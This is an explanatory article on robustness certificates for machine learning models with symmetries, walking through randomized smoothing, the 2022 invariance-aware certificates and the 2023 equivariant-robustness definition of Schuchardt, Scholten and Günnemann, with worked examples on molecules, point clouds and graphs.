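# Schuchardt and Günnemann on robustness certificates for models with symmetries

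## Robustness certificates and models with symmetries

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine learning model's prediction stays within stated limits for every input in a given set. Researchers look for such proofs because a trained model can change its output completely when someone alters the input by an amount too small for a person to see. Stating a certificate requires defining which inputs are close together, usually by a distance between lists of numbers, such as the pixel values of two images or the coordinates of two sets of points.

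This choice works badly for some data. A chemistry program stores a molecule as a table of atomic coordinates, and rotating the molecule by 90 degrees changes almost every entry, although it is still the same molecule. Graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges, have the same problem. A program stores a graph as a table showing which numbered nodes share an edge, so renumbering the nodes produces a different table. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) shows a small graph in which inserting and deleting four edges produces the original graph with its nodes in another order. The perturbation is large when measured by the number of edges changed, but the nodes should keep the same set of labels.

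Jan Schuchardt and Stephan Günnemann of the Technical University of Munich wrote two NeurIPS papers about this mismatch. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) keeps the ordinary definition of robustness and uses advance knowledge that a model ignores certain transformations to prove more about its robustness. In the 2023 paper, they and Yan Scholten revised the definition for tasks with symmetries, where the right prediction sometimes has to change along with the input.

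### Adversarial robustness, and what a proof adds

A model is adversarially robust when a small change to its input causes at most a small change to its prediction. Making this exact takes two distances and two numbers. Write f for the model, X for the clean input and X' for a perturbed one. An input distance d_in measures how far apart two inputs are, and an output distance d_out does the same for predictions. The budget ε limits the change to the input; the tolerance δ limits the change to the prediction. The prediction f(X) is robust if

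d_out(f(X), f(X')) ≤ δ for every X' with d_in(X, X') ≤ ε.

For a classifier, d_out is usually 0 when two labels agree and 1 when they differ, and δ is 0, so the label may not change. For a model that predicts the forces on the atoms of a molecule, d_out can be the average length of the difference between two force vectors, and δ some tolerable error. The definition is called "adversarial" because it must hold for every input within the budget, including the worst one. It doesn't require an attacker, so the guarantee also covers sensor noise and measurement error that stay within ε.

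The easy way to check a model is to attack it by searching for a nearby X' that changes the prediction. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a failed search shows only that this particular attack found nothing. Defenses that relied on such tests have a poor record. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recounts how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and how Tramèr and colleagues later got around thirteen published defenses by tailoring an attack to each.

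A certificate covers every input in its certified region, including those that no existing attack would find. Most methods sometimes fail to certify a robust prediction, but they do not certify one that isn't robust.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate gives no assurance that the prediction is correct or that the input was clean. If an attacker has already pushed an image well inside the wrong class, the certificate will apply to that wrong class. A model that gives every input the same label is certifiably robust everywhere. Experiments therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test predictions that are both correct and provably robust at a given perturbation size. This measure requires the true labels, so it describes a model on a benchmark and cannot settle whether a particular input in use is safe.

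White-box methods for producing certificates use the model's weights and layers to bound how far a perturbation can spread. They need adapting whenever the architecture changes, and they work poorly on large networks. Black-box methods use only the model's output probabilities. The main one is randomized smoothing, which both Munich papers build on.

### Gaussian randomized smoothing

Lecuyer and colleagues first used smoothing to prove robustness, and Cohen and colleagues then found the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise. Smoothing turns any classifier h, the base model, into a new classifier f, the smoothed model. Given an input X, f adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, runs h on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The prediction f(X) is the label that h returns most often.

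Let p be the probability that h returns this top label under the noise. If p exceeds one half, then f gives the same label to every perturbed input X' = X + Δ for which

‖Δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its inverse Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of that distribution lies. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64. With the same σ, the radius shrinks to 0.13 for p = 0.6 and grows to 1.16 for p = 0.99. The same formula applies to a point cloud, a set of N points in D-dimensional space, if one treats the N × D table of coordinates as a single list.

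Adding noise to X and X' gives two overlapping distributions, and the only known fact about h is that it gives the top label to a fraction p of the distribution around X. Among all classifiers consistent with that fact, the proof uses the worst case, which is the one that gives the top label least often around X'. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best test for telling two distributions apart, identifies this classifier. It gives the top label to the points that are most likely under the noise around X relative to the noise around X'. For two Gaussians of equal width, these are the points on the side away from X', so the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to Δ.

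Under this worst-case classifier, the top label has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ) at X'. In the worked case, a perturbation of length 0.4 lowers this probability from 0.9 to about 0.68, which is still a majority, and a perturbation of length 0.64 lowers it to one half. The real h cannot do worse, so the bound holds regardless of h's internal structure.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this certificate is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be certified without more information about h. For any perturbation longer than the radius, the flat-boundary classifier fits the known p, but its smoothed label changes. Symmetry is one kind of such information. The flat-boundary classifier gives different labels to some point clouds and their rotated copies, so a model whose output doesn't change under rotation cannot be this worst case. The "gray-box" certificates of the 2022 paper build on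 this by using known symmetries as well as the probability p.

The procedure estimates p because it can't be calculated exactly for a neural network. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top label, then 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower confidence bound on its probability. They used this bound in place of p in the formula. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. They set the error rate at 0.001, so for each input there was at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returned a radius within which the smoothed model was not robust. This chance comes from the random draw of the noise and does not depend on how someone picks the perturbation.

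Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the confidence bound stays slightly below 1, so the largest certifiable radius is just under 4σ. A larger σ raises this limit but obscures more of the input. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a smoothed model with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, only 12% of predictions could be certified at radius 3, and the share of images classified correctly fell to 44%. A perturbation of length 1 can change a single pixel over its full range of 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds.

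Randomized smoothing is still in active use, and NIST lists it among three classes of defense that have remained effective. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that answer in text about an image, though only against changes to the image. The main complaint is still the amount of computation it requires. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), a certified accuracy of 56% at radius 0.14 took 2,000 model runs per ImageNet photograph. The paper proposes a substitute that certifies with a single run but bounds the error only on average over inputs.

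### Groups, orbits and two kinds of symmetry

Mathematicians describe symmetries with groups. A group G is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. The rule must be associative, the set must contain an identity element that changes nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The rotations of space form a group, since one rotation followed by another is again a rotation and each can be reversed. The permutations of N items also form a group.

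A group action applies each element g of the group to an input X, giving a result written g·X. Applying g' and then g must give the same result as applying their combination once. The orbit of X is the set of all inputs g·X for g in the group, such as all orientations of a molecule or all numberings of a graph's nodes.

A model f is invariant under a group G if f(g·X) = f(X) for every g in G and every input X. For example, a point cloud classifier should give points sampled from the surface of a chair the label "chair" whichever way the chair is turned and whatever order the points are listed in. A model is equivariant if f(g·X) = g·f(X), so that its output transforms along with its input. Molecular forces behave this way, since rotating a molecule also rotates the force on each atom. Invariance is the special case in which the group's action leaves every output unchanged.

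The ordinary definition of robustness goes wrong even for a molecule of two atoms. Place the atoms at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), then rotate the molecule by 90 degrees, which moves them to (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Each atom has moved by √2, so the distance between the two tables of coordinates is 2. That is about three times the radius of 0.64 from the worked example, so the ordinary certificate does not cover the rotated copy, even if the model was built to ignore rotation. The definition also causes a problem for outputs. Suppose a force of one unit pushes the first atom outward, along (1, 0, 0). After the rotation, the correct force is (0, 1, 0), at a distance of √2 from the old one. A model that kept predicting (1, 0, 0) would be wrong but pass the ordinary test with δ = 0, while a correct model would fail any test with a small δ and a budget large enough to include the rotation.

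Whether a transformation is a symmetry depends on the task. Schuchardt and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a rotation-invariant distance could not distinguish a 6 from a 9. A model may also lack a symmetry that its task has. The 2022 certificates assume that the base model is invariant, while the 2023 definition assumes that the correct answer is equivariant, whether or not the model is.

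### Certifying against limited transformations

An older line of work, easily confused with these papers, also combines rotations and certificates. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) adds Gaussian noise to the rotation angle instead of the pixels. The smoothed model rotates an image by many random angles and takes the majority vote, and the same kind of formula then gives a radius in degrees. A rotated image has to be interpolated back onto the pixel grid, so rotating it by 10 degrees and then back does not quite restore the original. Fischer and colleagues bound this interpolation error and use a second layer of smoothing, on the pixels, to account for it.

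In one experiment, they attacked handwritten digits from MNIST with rotations of up to 10 degrees either way. Their smoothed model classified 98% of the attacked images correctly, and for 76% of those it could certify, without access to the original, that the label had not changed. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they reached a certified accuracy of 73% for rotations up to 30 degrees, although this figure formally covers only randomly chosen angles, because bounding the interpolation error over all angles took too much computation on large images.

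Such a certificate proves that the model's answer will not change when an image is rotated within a limited range of angles. It does not cover a perturbation that moves each atom of a molecule by its own small amount in its own direction. Schuchardt and Günnemann start with a base model whose architecture guarantees invariance under every rotation, and use that invariance to certify arbitrary perturbations. Limiting the angle would make little sense for their data, because a molecule rotated by 180 degrees is an ordinary input, whereas an upside-down photograph may be an odd one that a system could flag.

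## The 2022 paper: stronger certificates for invariant classifiers

Randomized smoothing certifies the smoothed model f, but designers build invariance into the base model h, and smoothing can destroy it. Suppose h ignores the size of a point cloud. If the cloud doubles in size while the noise keeps the same width σ, the noise distorts the cloud less, and f may predict a different label. Schuchardt and Günnemann therefore begin by proving that f inherits invariance under rotation, reflection, translation and permutation (Theorem 1). The Gaussian noise has equal width in every coordinate, so adding noise to a cloud X and then rotating it gives the same distribution as rotating X first and then adding noise. Since h ignores the rotation, it predicts each label with the same probability for noisy copies of X as for noisy copies of the rotated cloud, and f predicts the same label for both. The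 argument also works for renumbering the points, because every point receives the same kind of noise.

### Orbit-based certificates

Suppose f is rotation-invariant, an ordinary certificate for the prediction at X covers an input Z, and X' is a rotated copy of Z. Then f(X') = f(Z) because f is rotation-invariant, and f(Z) = f(X) because the certificate covers Z, so f(X') = f(X). Theorem 2, the orbit-based certificate, extends this to any group: if f is invariant, the certified region can grow to include the whole orbit of each of its members. The proof doesn't depend on smoothing and would also work with a white-box certificate, although Schuchardt and Günnemann knew of none for rotation-invariant models.

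Translation gives the simplest case. Take two points on a line and let an attacker move the first by 3.1 and the second by 2.9, so that Δ = (3.1, 2.9). The length of Δ is about 4.25, far outside the radius of 0.64 from the earlier worked example. But most of this perturbation is a shift of both points by 3, which a translation-invariant model ignores. Subtracting the shift leaves (0.1, −0.1), with a length of only 0.14, so the orbit-based certificate covers the perturbed input. In general, it covers X' whenever

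‖Δ − Δ̄‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Δ̄ moves every point by the average of all the movements in Δ.

On a plane with one axis for each point of the two-point input, the ordinary certified region is a disc of radius 0.64 around X. The orbit-based region is an infinitely long diagonal strip, 1.28 wide. Its area is infinite, but this overstates the protection against an attacker who knows about the symmetry. The perturbation (0.5, −0.5) contains no common shift and has length 0.71, so it lies outside both regions.

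For other groups, one checks a particular X' by finding the transformation that brings it closest to X and comparing the remaining distance with the radius. The best rotation comes from a singular value decomposition of X'ᵀX, which is a 3×3 matrix for points in space. If the model also ignores translation, one centers both clouds first. In the example of the two-atom molecule, a 90-degree turn moved it by a distance of 2, but the best rotation reduces that distance to zero, so the certificate covers the turned copy.

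With permutations, the task is to pair each point of X' with a point of X so that the sum of squared distances is as small as possible. The Hungarian algorithm does this in polynomial time. Combining permutations with rotations and translations gives a much harder problem, point cloud registration, for which Schuchardt and Günnemann know of no efficient exact solution. An approximate method is still safe, because any alignment it finds gives an upper bound on the smallest possible distance. If this bound is below the radius, the certificate covers X'. A poor alignment can only cause the check to miss an input that the certificate covers.

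### The strongest certificate that invariance allows

The orbit-based certificate uses invariance only after the smoothing proof is finished. Its radius therefore holds for every classifier that gives the top label to at least a fraction p of the noisy copies of X, including classifiers that are not invariant. To find out whether this makes the certificate weaker than necessary, Schuchardt and Günnemann repeat the worst-case argument over only the invariant classifiers in this set. The resulting certificate is tight, meaning that no stronger one can follow from p and the invariance alone.

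An invariant classifier must give the same label to a whole orbit, so its label for one representative determines the rest. For translation, the representative can be the copy whose first point lies at the origin, and for rotation in the plane, the copy whose first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. This removes the invariance constraint, since any rule for labeling representatives defines an invariant classifier. Noise around X and noise around X' each produce a distribution over representatives. The Neyman-Pearson lemma then identifies the worst-case labeling rule for these two distributions, as it did for ordinary smoothing.

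The density of a representative adds up the Gaussian density over its entire orbit. For a noisy cloud Z, this leads to the quantity

K_X(Z) = ∫ exp(−‖g·Z − X‖² / 2σ²) dη(g),

where the integral runs over all transformations g in the group G, and η is the Haar measure, which gives them all equal weight. The exponential is a Gaussian kernel: it is close to 1 when g·Z is near X and close to 0 when it is far away. K_X(Z) therefore measures how well Z matches X over all its orientations or positions. According to Theorem 3, the worst invariant classifier gives Z the top label when

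K_X'(Z) / K_X(Z) ≤ κ.

The threshold κ is the value at which this classifier gives the top label to exactly a fraction p of the noisy copies of X. If the classifier gives that label to more than half of the noisy copies of X', the prediction at X' is provably robust. The theorem covers translation in any dimension, and rotation with or without translation in two and three dimensions. Averaging over a group was already a common way to build invariant models, but here it follows from the invariance constraint alone.

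For translation, this approach gives the same certificate as the simpler orbit-based method, which is therefore already the best possible (Theorem 4). The representatives contain the positions of the other points relative to the first. These differences are themselves Gaussian, so the worst-case classifier again has a flat boundary, and the radius for ‖Δ − Δ̄‖ is the same.

For rotation, by contrast, Theorem 5 states that the tight certificate gives a strictly higher bound on the top label's probability at X' than the orbit-based one, unless X' is a rotated copy of X or p is 0 or 1. The proof uses a converse of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which implies that every classifier that reaches the ordinary worst case has a flat boundary, except on a set of probability zero. In the plane, a half turn takes every cloud Z to −Z, and if Z is far enough from a flat boundary, −Z lies on the other side.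 A rotation-invariant classifier therefore can't have such a boundary or be as bad as the ordinary worst case. In three dimensions, the same argument works with a half turn about one axis. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, and for rotation there is no simple formula that does.

### Computing the rotation certificate

The integral over rotations in the plane has a closed form that uses a Bessel function (Theorem 6). It depends on the noisy cloud Z through only four numbers, which measure how well Z lines up with X, with X', and with each of these turned by 90 degrees. Since Z is Gaussian, the four numbers are jointly Gaussian. One can therefore sample them directly from a four-dimensional normal distribution, however many points the cloud has, without running the neural network again.

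The calculation needs three estimates. The probability p comes from running h on noisy inputs, as in ordinary smoothing. The threshold κ comes from sampling the four numbers under noise around X, and the final probability comes from sampling them under noise around X'. The procedure replaces each estimate with a conservative confidence bound and adjusts the error rates so that all three bounds should hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence.

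Three-dimensional rotations have no such closed form, so Schuchardt and Günnemann integrate over one of the three rotation angles exactly and over the other two numerically, and sample from a 16-dimensional normal distribution. A tight certificate took 0.05 seconds on average in two dimensions and 6.3 seconds in three. For comparison, one of their 3D networks took 1.59 seconds to produce 11,000 noisy predictions on a graphics processor. The orbit-based check needs only a small matrix factorization.

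The tight certificate is also harder to use because it gives no single radius to report. It depends on the sizes of X and Δ relative to σ and on how Δ is oriented relative to X, so one has to evaluate it separately for each kind of perturbation.

### When the tight certificate helps

To measure the benefit, Schuchardt and Günnemann first varied these quantities directly, without a neural network. In one test, the attacker scales up the whole cloud, so that X' is a multiple of X. Alignment by rotation can't reduce this perturbation, so the orbit-based certificate is no better than the ordinary one. With σ = 0.5, a data norm ‖X‖ of 0.01 and p = 0.8, the orbit-based certificate covered perturbations up to length 0.4, while the tight certificate reached 0.73.

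A single point at the origin of the plane, with added noise of σ = 0.5, shows where the difference comes from. If a straight boundary is 0.42 away, 80% of the noisy copies fall on the near side, and moving the point 0.42 toward the boundary lowers this share to half. A rotation-invariant classifier can't have such a boundary, because its output for a single point depends only on the distance from the origin. Its worst-case boundary is a circle. A circle of radius 0.90 contains 80% of the noisy copies, and the point has to move 0.73 before only half of them remain inside.

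If the point is instead at a distance of 10 from the origin and the noise stays the same, a circle through the point is almost a straight line across the width of the noise. The worst invariant classifier then behaves like the ordinary one, and the advantage disappears. The same happens with larger clouds. When σ is small compared with ‖X‖, a noisy copy of X matches X well only when turned to nearly the right angle. This narrow range dominates the average over rotations, so comparing all orientations gives nearly the same answer as comparing only the best one.

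On a grid of 100 × 100 perturbation directions, the tight certificate beat the ordinary one everywhere when the data norm was a hundredth of σ and the perturbation norm was at most σ. As the data norm grew, the region of improvement shrank toward perturbations that are nearly pure rotations of X. At a data norm of ten times σ, the tight certificate improved on little besides these near-rotations, which the orbit-based certificate already handles.

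### Tests on point clouds

Whether the tight certificate is worth using therefore depends on how much noise a useful classifier can tolerate. Schuchardt and Günnemann tested this on two datasets. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-aided design models of objects in 40 categories, and they converted each model into a 3D cloud of 1,024 points. They also converted each handwritten digit in MNIST into a 2D cloud of 1,024 points, and merged 6 and 9 into one class.

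Their base models were versions of PointNet and DGCNN, two standard networks for point clouds. To make these invariant, they centered each cloud and rotated it to line up with its directions of greatest spread. Several poses fit these directions, partly because each axis can point either way, so they ran the model on every pose and averaged the outputs. A third model used a learned attention layer to combine the poses. They trained all the models on noisy clouds.

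The smoothed models stayed above 50% accuracy only for σ up to about 0.25. The average data norm was 10.67 for MNIST and 19.17 for ModelNet40, so at σ = 0.1 both averages were more than 100 times the noise level. This ratio is well within the range where the earlier analysis predicts no benefit.

In the main experiment, they added a random perturbation of length 0.1 to each test cloud and rotated the result by an angle of up to 10 degrees. They did this ten times for every cloud and angle, with σ = 0.1. They then measured the share of cases in which f classified the clean cloud correctly and a certificate proved that the perturbed cloud would receive the same label. For the black-box certificate, this share fell almost to zero at 2 degrees. For both gray-box certificates, it hardly changed with the angle. The tight certificate covered no perturbed cloud that the orbit-based certificate did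 not also cover.

The black-box certificate collapses because turning a digit of average norm by 2 degrees moves its table of coordinates by about 0.37, while no prediction can have a certified radius above about 0.32 with σ = 0.1 and 10,000 noisy copies per confidence bound, however consistent the model is. The collapse therefore shows how badly the ordinary distance fits the data, and any rotation-invariant classifier of similar size and noise level would have the same problem. The comparison between the two gray-box certificates is more informative, because Theorem 5 left open whether their difference would matter in practice. The difference persisted for angles up to 90 degrees, for perturbations between half and twice σ, and for all three models on ModelNet40.

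Under scaling attacks on the MNIST clouds, the two gray-box methods again had similar certified accuracy. With σ = 0.2, the certificates that used rotation invariance alone reached perturbations of about 0.62, while those that also used translation invariance still covered some predictions at 0.8. Translation invariance helped here because enlarging a cloud that isn't centered on the origin also shifts it, and these certificates can discount the shift.

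For practical use, the orbit-based certificate, which takes less compute, is the better choice unless a model can tolerate noise comparable in size to its data. Schuchardt and Günnemann also recommend the orbit-based certificates for applications and present the tight ones as a starting point for further research. They did not derive tight certificates for reflection or permutation, so it is unknown how much weaker the orbit-based certificates are in those cases. The experiments do not test the permutation certificate, and the paper does not cover the symmetries of graphs or flat images. Both gray-box certificates require exact invariance, so they do not apply to a model that has learned from rotated examples to ignore rotation only most of the time.

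### Does invariance cost robustness?

A larger certified region helps little if invariance makes the model itself less robust, and some research suggests that it can. Schuchardt and Günnemann cite *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021), in which Singla and colleagues examined how translation invariance harms the robustness of image classifiers. They also cite work by Tramèr and colleagues (2020) and by Kamath and colleagues (2021) on data augmentation, which adds altered examples to the training set. Augmentation against small pixel changes made models less robust to transformations such as rotation, and augmentation against such transformations made them less robust to small pixel changes. But the augmented models learned approximate invariance from examples, whereas the 2022 certificates require a model that is invariant by design.

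Other evidence favors symmetry. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo found that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable than regular networks to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs) and ImageNet. These architectures are meant to handle geometric changes, so the result has little bearing on attacks that alter each pixel separately.

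Schuchardt and Günnemann reply that they aim to bound the robustness a model actually has and do not try to resolve a possible trade-off. Their formulas show where one would appear. Invariance enlarges the region that a given probability p can certify, but it may also change p. If an invariant network labels noisy inputs less consistently than an ordinary one, p falls and the radius shrinks. Alignment cannot offset this loss against a perturbation with no rotational or translational part. The experiments don't show which effect is larger, because Schuchardt and Günnemann certify only invariant models and never compare them with ordinary networks trained the same way.

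More recently, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) made that comparison using attacks. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, they added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to convolutional networks, the standard kind for images. They then attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD, which use the model's gradient to find harmful changes to the pixels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the modified networks withstood the attacks better than standard ones, without any training on adversarial examples. The best design ran ordinary and equivariant layers side by side and joined their outputs. These results count against the idea that symmetry always reduces robustness, though they come from attacks and not a proof.

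Wang and colleagues also report "certified" bounds, but these come from CLEVER, which estimates how steeply a model's output can change near an input. Because this estimate can be too low, the resulting radius is not a proven certificate. Their theory shows that, under suitable conditions, this steepness is the same for every rotated copy of an input. This makes a model equally robust in all orientations, but it doesn't make it more robust than an ordinary network in any of them. They acknowledge that equivariant networks remain susceptible to perturbations that point away from the orbit, the ones that alignment cannot remove.

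## The 2023 paper: what robustness means when predictions should change with the input

The orbit-based certificate proves that an invariant classifier gives the same label throughout an enlarged region. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper did not discuss whether the label should stay the same there. Suppose a rotation-invariant classifier correctly labels a point cloud shaped like a 6. The certificate also covers the cloud rotated by 180 degrees, which is shaped like a 9. The proof is valid because the classifier labels both clouds "6", but that label is wrong for the rotated cloud.

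Schuchardt and Günnemann merged 6 and 9 into one class for their experiments, which removed this conflict. Their theorem doesn't require this, because it refers only to the model's symmetry. The 2023 definition starts from the task's symmetry instead. It treats the task as an unknown function y that gives the correct answer y(X) for every input X, and assumes that y is equivariant under a known group G. The model f is a learned approximation of y and need not share its symmetry. G can contain every rotation when the task is to predict molecular forces, but it can't contain the half turn when the task is to classify digits.

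### Measuring the change to the input

One might try to keep the ordinary distance and raise the budget ε until it covers all rotated copies. For the two-atom molecule described earlier, with atoms at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), covering a 90-degree turn takes a budget of 2. But the same budget lets an attacker move the first atom to (−1, 0, 0), on top of the second, and a correct force prediction would have to change completely. Schuchardt and colleagues reject larger budgets for this reason. They look instead for a new distance d̂, built from the original distance d_in, that meets three requirements:

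- All transformed copies of a perturbed input are equally far from the clean input: d̂(X, g·X') = d̂(X, X') for every g in G.
- The new distance never exceeds the original one: d̂(X, X') ≤ d_in(X, X').
- Among all functions that meet these two conditions, d̂ is the largest.

If copies could lie at different distances, a model might pass the test on X' and still give a completely different prediction for a rotated copy outside the budget. The upper bound ensures that sensor noise and other small errors still count as small. Maximality rules out useless distance functions, such as one that is zero for every pair of inputs.

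According to Proposition 1, exactly one function meets all three requirements:

d̂(X, X') = min d_in(X, g·X'), where the minimum runs over every g in G.

They call it the action-induced distance. It is the distance that remains after one transforms X' to match X as closely as possible.

The proof is short. Let γ be any function that meets the first two conditions. Then, for every g,

γ(X, X') = γ(X, g·X') ≤ d_in(X, g·X').

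The equality holds because γ treats all transformed copies alike, and the inequality holds because γ never exceeds the original distance. Since this is true for every g, γ(X, X') can't be greater than the minimum. The minimum also meets both conditions, which the published proof leaves implicit. Replacing X' with a transformed copy doesn't change the set of copies the minimum is taken over, so the minimum stays the same. That set includes X' itself, so the minimum can't exceed d_in(X, X'). The minimum is therefore the largest function that meets both conditions.

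This specifies how to account for symmetry once someone has chosen d_in, but not how to choose it. For a point cloud, d_in could be the Euclidean distance between the two tables of coordinates or the largest distance that any single point moves, and each would lead to a different d̂.

### Point clouds and graphs

When the distance is Euclidean and the group contains permutations, rotations and translations, d̂ is the registration distance, the smallest distance between two point clouds that registration can achieve.

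For graphs, the group consists of all ways to renumber the nodes, and d_in counts the edges that someone has inserted or deleted. Take three nodes with a single edge between nodes 1 and 2, then move this edge so that it joins nodes 2 and 3. The ordinary distance is 2, one deletion and one insertion. But exchanging the numbers 1 and 3 turns the new graph back into the old one, so d̂ is zero. (Schuchardt and colleagues count changed entries in the table of connections. Each undirected edge occupies two entries, so their ordinary distance for this example is 4.)

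If someone adds the edge between 2 and 3 and keeps the original edge, the new graph has two edges. Renumbering can't change the number of edges, so d̂ is one insertion. In general, d̂ is the graph edit distance with insertions and deletions weighted equally.

Schuchardt and colleagues contribute the argument for using the two distances to define robustness, and do not claim to have invented either one. The argument also covers distances that already ignore symmetry. The Chamfer distance, for example, compares two point clouds by the distance from each point to the nearest point in the other cloud, so the order of the points has no effect. Minimizing over permutations leaves it unchanged, and earlier results that use it for invariant classifiers remain compatible with the new definition.

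A budget of ε on d̂ allows exactly the inputs reachable by an ordinary perturbation of size at most ε followed by any transformation in G. The orbit-based certificate has a certified region of the same form, but that region follows from the model's invariance. Under d̂, the task's symmetry determines which inputs a robust model has to handle, whatever the model's own symmetry.

### Measuring the change to the prediction

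The correct prediction may change along with the input. Schuchardt and colleagues use the example of a drone that films a moving object. When the drone turns, the predicted path in the image should turn too, even if the camera adds noise. They therefore undo the transformation before comparing predictions, and measure

d_out(f(X), g⁻¹·f(g·X')),

where g⁻¹ is the inverse of g.

Suppose the correct force on an atom is (1, 0) and g rotates the plane by 90 degrees counterclockwise. A correct model predicts (0, 1) for the rotated molecule. Rotating this prediction back gives (1, 0), so the error is zero. If a model still predicts (1, 0) for the rotated molecule, rotating its prediction back gives (0, −1), so the error is √2. The ordinary comparison swaps these two errors, as in the example of the two-atom molecule.

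The new comparison also separates the effect of the rotation from the effect of noise. If a small perturbation makes the model predict (0.1, 1) for the rotated molecule, rotating this prediction back gives (1, −0.1). The remaining error of 0.1 is due to the perturbation.

Minimizing over the group is harmless for inputs, because a rotated molecule is still the same molecule, but not for outputs, where only one rotation of the prediction is correct and the rotation of the input determines which one. If we minimized over the group for outputs too, the model that keeps predicting (1, 0) would also have an error of zero, because some rotation always carries one force of length 1 onto another. The error would depend only on the length of the predicted force, not on its direction.

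The three-node graph has the same problem. Suppose a model must label each node "connected" or "isolated". Nodes 1 and 2 are connected at first, and node 3 is isolated. After the edge moves, nodes 2 and 3 are connected and node 1 is isolated. A model that repeats its old list of labels is wrong about two nodes, yet a comparison that allowed any reordering would show no error. Undoing the specific exchange of nodes 1 and 3 reveals both mistakes.

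### Definition 1

These two measurements combine into the definition. Assume that the task y is equivariant under G. A prediction f(X) is (G, d_in, d_out, ε, δ)-equivariant-robust if

max d_out(f(X), g⁻¹·f(g·X')) ≤ δ,

where the maximum runs over every g in G and every X' with d_in(X, X') ≤ ε.

An adversary first perturbs X by at most ε and then applies any transformation in G, which does not count toward ε. The model makes a prediction for the resulting input, and the transformation is then undone on that prediction. The result must never differ from the prediction for the clean input by more than δ. The model therefore has to withstand small perturbations and also be approximately equivariant around X.

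The condition on X' uses the original distance d_in, although the definition is meant to replace that distance. If the condition used d̂, a rotated molecule would count as a perturbation X' of size zero, and the adversary could choose the identity for g. The comparison would then not undo the rotation, and a correct force model would be judged non-robust. Keeping the perturbation separate from the transformation ensures that the comparison undoes the right transformation.

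The definition also constrains predictions for symmetric inputs. Exchanging nodes 1 and 2 in the original three-node graph leaves the model's input unchanged. If the model gave these nodes different labels, undoing the exchange would swap the labels and produce an error even without any perturbation (δ = 0). A robust model therefore has to give both nodes the same label, as the equivariant task does.

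In an appendix, Schuchardt and colleagues extend the definition to limits on how far each point or node may change, and to cases where only some of the predictions matter. For example, if only node 1 is of interest and the adversary swaps nodes 1 and 3, the label for node 1 appears in third place. One has to undo the swap before picking out the label, or the comparison will involve the wrong node.

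### Special cases

If G contains only the identity, there is no transformation to undo, and the definition becomes ordinary adversarial robustness. If G acts on the input but does not change the labels, as in point cloud classification, the model has to give the same label to every transformed copy of every nearby input.

If ε is zero, the adversary can only apply transformations, and δ becomes a bound on the equivariance error, which researchers often use to evaluate models with symmetries. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) ran fourteen tests on 64 pretrained models that predict the energy and forces of groups of atoms. In one test, they rotated a small cluster at random and measured how far the predicted forces failed to rotate with it. For models with built-in equivariance, the error is no larger than numerical noise.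 It is larger for a model that has learned rotation from examples, and shows how much the model's output still depends on orientation. They call such tests certifications, but testing sampled rotations does not prove a bound for every rotation, as Definition 1 would require.

The definition is harder to apply to limited transformations, such as the small image rotations that Fischer and colleagues certify. Rotations of up to 10 degrees do not form a group, because two of them can add up to 20 degrees. But digits have this kind of symmetry, since a slightly tilted 6 is still a 6. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest taking the maximum over only part of the group, which gives a weaker version of their definition. One could also choose d_in so that the budget covers exactly the slightly rotated images, but this is ordinary robustness with an unusual distance.

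### What the definition takes for granted

The definition requires knowing the task's symmetry in advance, and choosing the wrong group can make a correct model fail and an incorrect one pass. If G contained all rotations for digits, a classifier that correctly told 6 from 9 would fail, and one that confused them could pass. Too small a group can hide errors. Hänseroth and Dreßler note that many architectures for atomic systems build in rotations but not reflections, although the true energy stays the same under both. Such a model could satisfy the definition when G contains only rotations and fail it when G also contains reflections.

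The main text also assumes that the group action preserves distance, so d_in(g·X, g·X') = d_in(X, X'). This holds for rotations, reflections, translations and permutations under Euclidean distance. It fails for scaling, since doubling the size of two point clouds doubles the distance between them. A possible remedy is to minimize over transformations of both inputs instead of only the perturbed one, but under scaling this would put every pair almost at distance zero, because both clouds could be shrunk toward a single point. Schuchardt and colleagues observe that whenever this double minimum is smaller than the single one, it violates their requirement that d̂ be as large as possible.

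For such cases they describe an alternative definition, which also transforms the clean input and undoes both transformations before comparing the predictions. It requires robustness for all transformed copies of the clean input at once, whereas Definition 1 concerns the prediction for one particular input. They consider the alternative a less faithful generalization of ordinary robustness and recommend that anyone who uses it say so.

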